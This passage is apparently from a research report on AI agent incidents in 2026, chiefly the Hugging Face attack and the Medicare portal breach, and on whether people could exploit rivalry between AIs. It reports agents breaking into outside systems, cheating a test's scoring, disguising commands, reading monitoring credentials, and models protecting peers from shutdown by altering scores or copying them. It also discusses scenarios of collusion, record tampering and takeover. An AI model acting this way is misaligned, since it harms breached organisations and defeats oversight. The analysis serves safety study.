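On the same day as OpenAI's report, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, also a non-profit, published their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of nearly ten a minute.

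Within a few hours of the first message on the board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they found a general way to cheat the test within four hours but wrongly believed that the scoring system would catch them if they used it. An agent that joined about ten hours after the board began gave the others hundreds of assignments. The attack on Hugging Face started less than three days after the board did, and about 700 agents took part.

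Hugging Face's records measure the pace from the other side. They contain about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, unevenly spread:

| Date | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

This came to more than five actions a minute on the busiest day. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so their number indicates effort more than progress.

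Much of the agents' speed came from their number. They worked in parallel and at night, and each could build on what the others had posted. The 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages in five days, which is only about 58 each, a number an office worker could manage. The attack lasted more than two days, which gave people time to step in, unlike machine-speed trading, which can move a price before a person notices. OpenAI responded late because it did not notice the attack, and stopping its tests faster would have made little difference.

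### The Australian Medicare portal

A quieter incident took far longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. The times below are Australian.

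| Date and time | Event | Time since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 04:00–05:00 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | at most 54 days |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 days |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 days |
| 15 September, 17:26 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | 88 days |
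| 15 September, 18:00 | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 days |

Press reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, usually put the time between the access and OpenAI's email at 84 days. That count runs from 18 June, the date of the access in America, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australia. The actual interval was a few hours short of 83 days.

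Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the access, which it found in a review of billions of past training and test runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the Medicare incident might have stayed unknown. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

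OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. At the hearing, Kwon said the company should have told those affected much sooner and had learned to pass on even partial information.

Services Australia was also slow, for simpler reasons. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. The email went unread for 35 and a half hours, until a Friday afternoon. Staff began checking the claim on the Monday and confirmed it on the Tuesday. They rated the incident low in impact, which partly excuses the nine days it took to reach the prime minister's office. The website held no sensitive records, and the agent was no longer active there.

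### Other incidents

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. On 30 July its rival Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest incident three to four months after it began. Meta has also reported a breach by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it would notify the authorities there "within a matter of days, or sooner", but says it has had no Australian case that would test this promise.

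The fastest official reaction was to a trivial case. On 10 August, ABC News reported that a user's AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about it the next day, but the notice only gave advice.

### The intervals side by side

The next table gives each organisation its own row, because each discovered the same event at a different time.

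| Incident and organisation | Onset to discovery | Discovery to containment | Discovery to government knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's server, agents gain control on 26 June | about a day | 8 days, then undone within 2 | not known |
| Hugging Face attack, as Hugging Face saw it | about 2 days | at most 14 hours | at most 3 days |
| Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI saw it | 8 days | 5.5 hours to the first stop, 10 days to the last copy | at most 2 days |
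| Medicare portal, as OpenAI saw it | at most 54 days | at least 34 days | at least 29 days |
| Medicare portal, as Services Australia saw it | 84 days | 4 days | same agency, but 8 days to the prime minister's office |

For Hugging Face, government knowledge is dated from the company's report to law enforcement, which it had made by 16 July. For OpenAI, it is dated from the public statement of 21 July, though officials may have heard earlier. The Medicare incident counts as contained when the portal was taken offline.

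Most of the dates come from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine how the company had responded. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the researchers' report therefore does not establish when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour. The agents' records were not wholly reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers checked, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

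Two independent records strengthen the evidence. Hugging Face's logs match OpenAI's on when the attack ended, but the first action they record is on 9 July, two days before OpenAI dates the break-in. Counting from 9 July would double Hugging Face's time to discovery to about four days. The Australian emails are even stronger evidence because their writers were dealing with the incident at the time rather than explaining it afterwards.

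Two incidents out of more than a hundred are a poor sample, and they probably make detection look faster than it usually was. The Hugging Face attack was large and noisy enough to set off alarms, but other cases have surfaced only because someone went back and looked for them. In October OpenAI was still spending more than $500,000 a day on that search. For the cases it has yet to find, the time to detection is still growing.

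The agents were also cooperating rather than competing, sharing tools and dividing up work to pass a test. They did research ways to alter their transcripts, but to fool the scoring system, not to hide from their owners. Agents that compete with each other or hide from their owners might be noticed more quickly or more slowly, and we can't tell which from these cases.

### Legislators' questions

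American legislators reacted within weeks but got answers slowly. Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and it provided some of them on 31 August, according to *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026). On 9 September, 50 days after OpenAI's public statement, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry by sending the company a letter with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen asked it to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, Business Standard, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already investigated and published a detailed report.

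The Australian committee questioned OpenAI in person 26 days after the email about Medicare. Long after the agents had stopped, legislators in both countries were still finding out what had happened. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation to fully establish the causes could take weeks or months.

### Deadlines for reporting

California, New York and the European Union have written deadlines into law or into rules that support it.

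| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Not specified | "without undue delay" |
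| The EU's voluntary code of practice for those models | The developer learns that its model was involved | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

OpenAI would have met any of these deadlines in the Hugging Face case, since it made its statement the day after it identified its agents. In the Medicare case it would have missed every deadline set in hours or days. All the deadlines run from when the company knows, which in this case was 12 August, so even an immediate report would have reached Australia 54 days after the access. A report at the 72-hour deadline would have arrived after 57 days, and one at the 15-day deadline after 69.

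The Medicare incident probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's law. Most of the law's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophic harm. One further category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents might fit that category. Reports under the law also go to the state's emergency services office, not to the organisation that the agent broke into.

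OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents, published on 16 September, leaves similar room for delay. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six working days and those that need a little investigation within twelve. Incidents that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". Waiting to publish until someone has fixed the weakness is reasonable, but it doesn't justify delay in telling the victim. The Australian government is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome.

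A reporting deadline also covers only the time until the company sends its message. Even with a deadline, OpenAI's email about Medicare would have gone to a mailbox that someone opened once a day.

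## Whether people could use an opening created by AI rivalry

People can use an opening only if they recognize it, decide what to do and carry out the decision before it closes. Past crises provide times for all three stages, but adding up a typical time for each and checking whether the total fits can give a badly wrong answer.

### Why typical times cannot be added

Suppose that each stage takes one hour in 60 per cent of crises and 100 hours in the other 40 per cent. The median of each stage is one hour, and the three medians add up to three hours. But a response takes three hours only if every stage goes quickly. If a delay in one stage has no connection with delays in the others, the chance of this is

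0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

or about one in five. Most crises have at least one slow stage, and the median of the whole response is 102 hours.

In real crises delays tend to occur together, because one cause can slow several stages. Ambiguous evidence makes a crisis hard to recognise and then gives advisers more to argue about. Overwork among staff can also slow several stages. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI company's response into the time from an AI agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. A surge of flags could lengthen the last two stages. At Anthropic, people review about 50 records of agents' work a week, so an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take them 100 weeks to review at that pace. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

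If the same 40 per cent of crises are slow at every stage, 60 per cent of responses take 3 hours and the rest take 300 hours.

| Length of the opening | In time if delays are unrelated | In time if delays occur together |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 22% | 60% |
| 150 hours | 65% | 60% |
| 250 hours | 94% | 60% |

Linked delays therefore make people more likely to act in time when the opening is short and less likely when it is long, because a long opening leaves enough time to recover from one delay but not from three.

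For the same reason, it is a mistake to combine the fastest recognition in one crisis with the fastest decision in another. Nobody has ever managed that combined response, so complete responses to single crises are safer evidence.

The stages can also overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can work before anyone understands the problem. It adds that a response that misses the deadline can still be useful, since stopping the source late may prevent further damage even if it doesn't undo the earlier damage.

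### Ten minutes, three days and three months

The three openings below are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, not forecasts. Each starts when AI systems begin to act against one another, and people must complete a useful measure, such as shutting one system down, before the opening ends. The table shows the stage at which each body would run out of time if it moved at recorded speeds.

| Body | Ten minutes | Three days | Three months |
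|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis group | Recognition, or decision if its members hear at once | Decision, at the pace of Cuba; just in time, at the pace of the Mayaguez | In time, if leaders notice |
| Central bank | Decision | Recognition, at the pace of 2022; in time, at the pace of 1987 | In time for a panic; decision for a slow problem |
| Security Council | Decision | Usually decision | Implementation, or decision if a permanent member objects |
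| AI companies | Recognition, or implementation at best | Recognition in the worst cases; in time in the best | In time, sometimes barely |

A ten-minute opening is too short for any of them to use. The American officials who raised the military alert in 1973 needed an hour to gather, and the Federal Reserve took most of a day to publish one sentence in 1987. The companies come closest to acting in time. Pistillo and colleagues report that, in an incident OpenAI disclosed, an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Even if the monitor had flagged the behaviour instantly, the company would still have missed a ten-minute opening.

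Such a short opening is plausible. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, reports that attackers take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they enter to a second, and that the fastest on record took 27 seconds. People can respond at that speed only if someone has authorised the response in advance, as NATO had for its pilots over Estonia. Stock exchanges also authorise trading halts in advance, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that they set the thresholds while everyone is calm.

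Whether people could use a three-day opening would depend on the case. American forces boarded the Mayaguez 2 days and 18 hours after its seizure, but the crew was no longer aboard. Three days after the U-2 flight over Cuba, Kennedy had known about the missiles for only a day, and most of his advisers still expected to attack. In 2022, the Bank of England took four days to learn that pension funds could not cope alone. The Security Council adopted a resolution within three days in three of the nine crises compared earlier, and one of those resolutions was only procedural.

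Hugging Face ended the July attack within three days if OpenAI's date for the break-in is right, but its own logs indicate that it took longer. OpenAI did not notice the attack for eight days. Anthropic says its staff almost always review a flagged record within a week of the agent's work. That pace is reasonable for routine checks, but the review comes too late if the opening has already closed.

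Three months would be enough for every crisis group decision covered here, and for the Federal Reserve's slowest purchases in 2020. It would not have been enough for the Fed's supervisors, who watched Silicon Valley Bank's problems for sixteen months, or for the World Health Organization's Ebola declaration in 2014. The Security Council would probably have passed some resolution in that time, but a UN peacekeeping contingent takes about six months to arrive. In the Medicare case, 88 days passed between the agent's access and the closing of the portal, which is just under three months, but the agent had left long before the portal closed.

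The three stages would also involve more than one body. A company would probably notice the conflict, a government would decide what to do about it, and the company would carry out the order. The table leaves out the time each handover takes. A very fast decision would not help much if the other stages stayed slow. Even if a president had ordered OpenAI to shut down its agents within minutes of the company's public statement on 21 July, the order would have come ten days after the break-in, and the company needed eight more days to find the last copy.

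### Reasons to expect usable openings

The optimists' simplest argument is that rivalry may last. If the balance of power that Millidge imagines in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* held for years, institutions that respond much more slowly could take part. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, the struggle between AI systems lasts most of the autumn of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo of the project finds that story a little too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises.

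Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a reason to doubt that rivalry would last. The first system to gain substantial power would probably use it to stop others from catching up, before they can defend themselves. Even a long rivalry may contain only short openings. In the scenario, the Chinese system Deep-1 receives the stolen copy of Agent-4, and the two join forces within weeks without telling their owners. Conflict between AI systems then continues for months, but there is no quarrel between those two for people to exploit.

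If openings came repeatedly, people would not have to be quick every time. Suppose they had a 10 per cent chance of using each one. Over ten openings, the chance of using at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

This assumes that failures are independent. If people missed the first opening because nobody was watching, they would probably miss the second for the same reason. The systems would also learn from a failed attempt what people are likely to try.

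People might also benefit from rivalry without using an opening, in a way that doesn't depend on how fast governments can act. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models AIs that are far stronger than people and care nothing for their welfare, but want what people produce. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much drives them away and loses future income, so it takes less. Even without rivals, a patient AI would leave people enough to keep them productive. The worst outcome in the model occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI gives little weight to the future.

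The protection in Thompson's model depends on people being able to leave for an AI that treats them better. They would need to know which AI treated them best, and the AIs would have to keep competing for them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion, conflict and failure to coordinate as the three basic ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong, and includes a case study of algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market. If AIs agreed to divide up the world's population, people would lose the option to leave.

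Rivalry might shorten response time most directly by leading one AI to inform on another. A conspiracy among many systems fails if one member gains more by exposing the rest, and people could offer a reward for doing so. A good tip could cut the time people need to recognize the problem from weeks to minutes.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competing company's system, to examine each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's, so the results look ambiguous to the human experts. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be dangerous, but copies already exist elsewhere.

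Steven, the scenario's author, still thinks the truth gives an honest AI an advantage, because a false story eventually conflicts with the facts. That may be right in the long run, but in a three-day opening people might have to choose between two accusations before the false one was disproved. A tip would be much more useful if it pointed to evidence people could check for themselves, such as the address of a hidden server.

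It's also uncertain whether AIs would inform on each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study of eight leading models, found that they tried to protect another AI from shutdown, though nobody had told them to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), they sometimes changed the other model's test scores or secretly copied it to a different server. Google DeepMind had suggested shortly before that earlier findings of AIs resisting their own shutdown came largely from the wording of the instructions. Dawn Song, who led the study, answers that its instructions never mentioned protecting a peer. But having worked alongside another model in a test is very different from competing with it for power, so the result is weak evidence about real rivals.

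Some institutions do act within hours. South Korea's parliament voted down martial law in less than three hours, and central banks have moved overnight. These institutions already had the legal power to act and knew what had happened. Pistillo and colleagues mention two American proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would give emergency powers over AI to the secretaries of commerce and homeland security. This authority would shorten the decision stage, but it would do little for a secretary who didn't know that anything was wrong.

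### Reasons to expect people to be too late

People would need signs to recognise an opening, and AI systems may be able to hide them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that human oversight will break down rapidly as AI systems outgrow people's ability to notice or understand bad behaviour, and that a system with hostile aims could fake good ones during training and wait. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. People now review less than 0.01 per cent of the work that AI agents do inside the leading companies. Other AI systems check most of the rest, and they may share the agents' blind spots or even collude with them.

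The July 2026 incident shows that monitoring tools are themselves exposed. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring software. Rivalry could also be harder to detect than misbehaviour by a single system. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), on the use of AI in smaller wars, warns that some failures may exist only in the interaction between two models. An inspector who examined each model separately might find nothing wrong.

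But a system in a conflict has to hide from its rivals too, and they may be better at finding it than people are. Fighting also tends to do damage, which somebody usually notices. Better monitoring could also help. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) looks at how outsiders could detect a loss of control over AI from public traces, such as internet records and developers' forums. Human investigators need hours, days or weeks to piece these together, so it recommends that software collect and sort the traces while people judge the anomalies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree on whether people would detect a hostile AI before it had taken control. Recognition was the slowest stage at OpenAI even though the agents were hardly trying to hide from their owners, so concealment is probably the strongest argument against the optimists.

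Trying to use an opening might also close it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down, so each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for an attack. Governments need days to move people and equipment, and rival AIs that saw this could settle their dispute and respond to the common threat. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers a different danger, that one AI might attack people first to gain an advantage over its rivals, which could draw the others in.

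Rivals can't always make peace quickly, though. Steven argues in his commentary on the scenario that each AI would like to cooperate for as long as that helped it and then seize power alone. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner stay loyal only because neither can win without the other. An AI that could not trust a settlement might prefer people's help, especially if it could believe their promise to leave it running. *Formal Analysis* suggests combining jointly monitored off-switches with international agreements, so that an AI with acceptable aims would have less reason to fear people and confront them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is less hopeful about bargaining, because a deal depends on a balance of power and strong imbalances between human groups have usually ended badly for the weaker side. If so, people should bargain early, while they still control the electricity.

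The speed of AI systems could also make it hard for people to use an opening. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator control over several of its computer clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's timeline, and they were far from superintelligent. OpenAI ran some 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues roughly estimate that reading what the agents wrote would take a person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. Nobody could follow a conflict on that scale without AI advisers, and people would then have to judge whether those advisers were loyal.

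Deferring to people could put the safer AI at a disadvantage. Steven points out that a well-behaved system asks permission before important or illegal actions, while a hostile one acts without asking. If Elara-3 must wait two days for a committee's decision, it can't respond any sooner, however fast it thinks. Giving it more freedom would let it respond faster, but would remove the human control that made it safer.

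Physical limits can slow down a fast-thinking AI. In the scenario, the three AIs make their bargain within days but need nearly a year to manufacture the chips that enforce it. Such limits could leave people with long openings even in a conflict that began at machine speed, but they matter much less if the rivals fight by copying themselves and breaking into each other's computers.

### Is the past a fair comparison?

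Most recorded crises had people on both sides. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Kremlin's letters travelled as slowly as Washington's, so slowness put neither government at a disadvantage. A response time that was good enough against Khrushchev might be far too slow against an AI system, which doesn't sleep or hold meetings. Epidemics and the price crashes caused by trading programs are better comparisons, because they did not pause while people decided what to do. Institutions usually did worse in these, and the fastest successes came from rules written beforehand.

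The imbalance of power may be a bigger difference than speed. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical analogies for superintelligence, including the Norman conquest of England and the division of Africa among European states. The African case is closer to AI rivalry because several stronger powers were competing over the same weaker peoples. Competition did not save most of those peoples, though Ethiopia is the best-known exception. Its emperor, Menelik II, bought weapons from Italy's rivals and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, but he had spent years building up his army. His success suggests that weaker parties can exploit a rivalry, but that they need a long one. People today start from a stronger position than Menelik because they own the data centres and power stations, but it's unclear how long that advantage would last.

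The record also favours crises that somebody noticed. Suppose that historians find that institutions responded in time in 70 per cent of recorded crises, but that half of all crises passed unnoticed and left no record. The true rate would then be

0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

Only one crisis in three would have had a timely response. Nobody knows what share of crises go unnoticed, though OpenAI's search of its old records found many incidents that its monitors had missed. The figures also leave out threats that officials settled too quietly to leave a record, and they include long waits when nobody was in a hurry. Both make institutions look less responsive than they are, so institutions facing an obvious deadline might do better than their averages.

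Institutions can also learn to respond faster. Eijking's article for BISA notes that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic both led more international organisations to set up rapid response mechanisms. The G7 now has one for threats to democracy, and the UN's food and agriculture agency has one for animal diseases. The World Health Organization took 138 days to declare an Ebola emergency in 2014 and 12 days in 2026. OpenAI may have improved much faster. If the incident that its monitor flagged within 15 minutes came after the July attack, as seems likely, the company cut its discovery time from eight days to 15 minutes in a few months. However, this is a single incident that the company chose to publish, so it may not be typical.

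Most institutions learn far more slowly than that. American stock exchanges took almost three years after the Flash Crash to start using their better safeguard. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, capabilities would double nearly nine times before an equally slow reform took effect, and the reform would have to deal with systems very unlike the ones that prompted it. AI systems would also be learning from each incident.

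Institutions can measure how fast they respond before a real conflict happens. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff who are checking real luggage, and records how often the staff spot them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in the work of AI agents in the same way, to see how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. A company could also plant signs of a conflict between two of its systems and time how long it took someone to stop one of them. The response would probably be a little faster than in a real conflict, because people are more alert when they suspect a test. But the test would measure the institution that would have to respond, on a problem similar to the real one. Companies have let outsiders test their automatic monitors, but none has published such a test of the people behind them.
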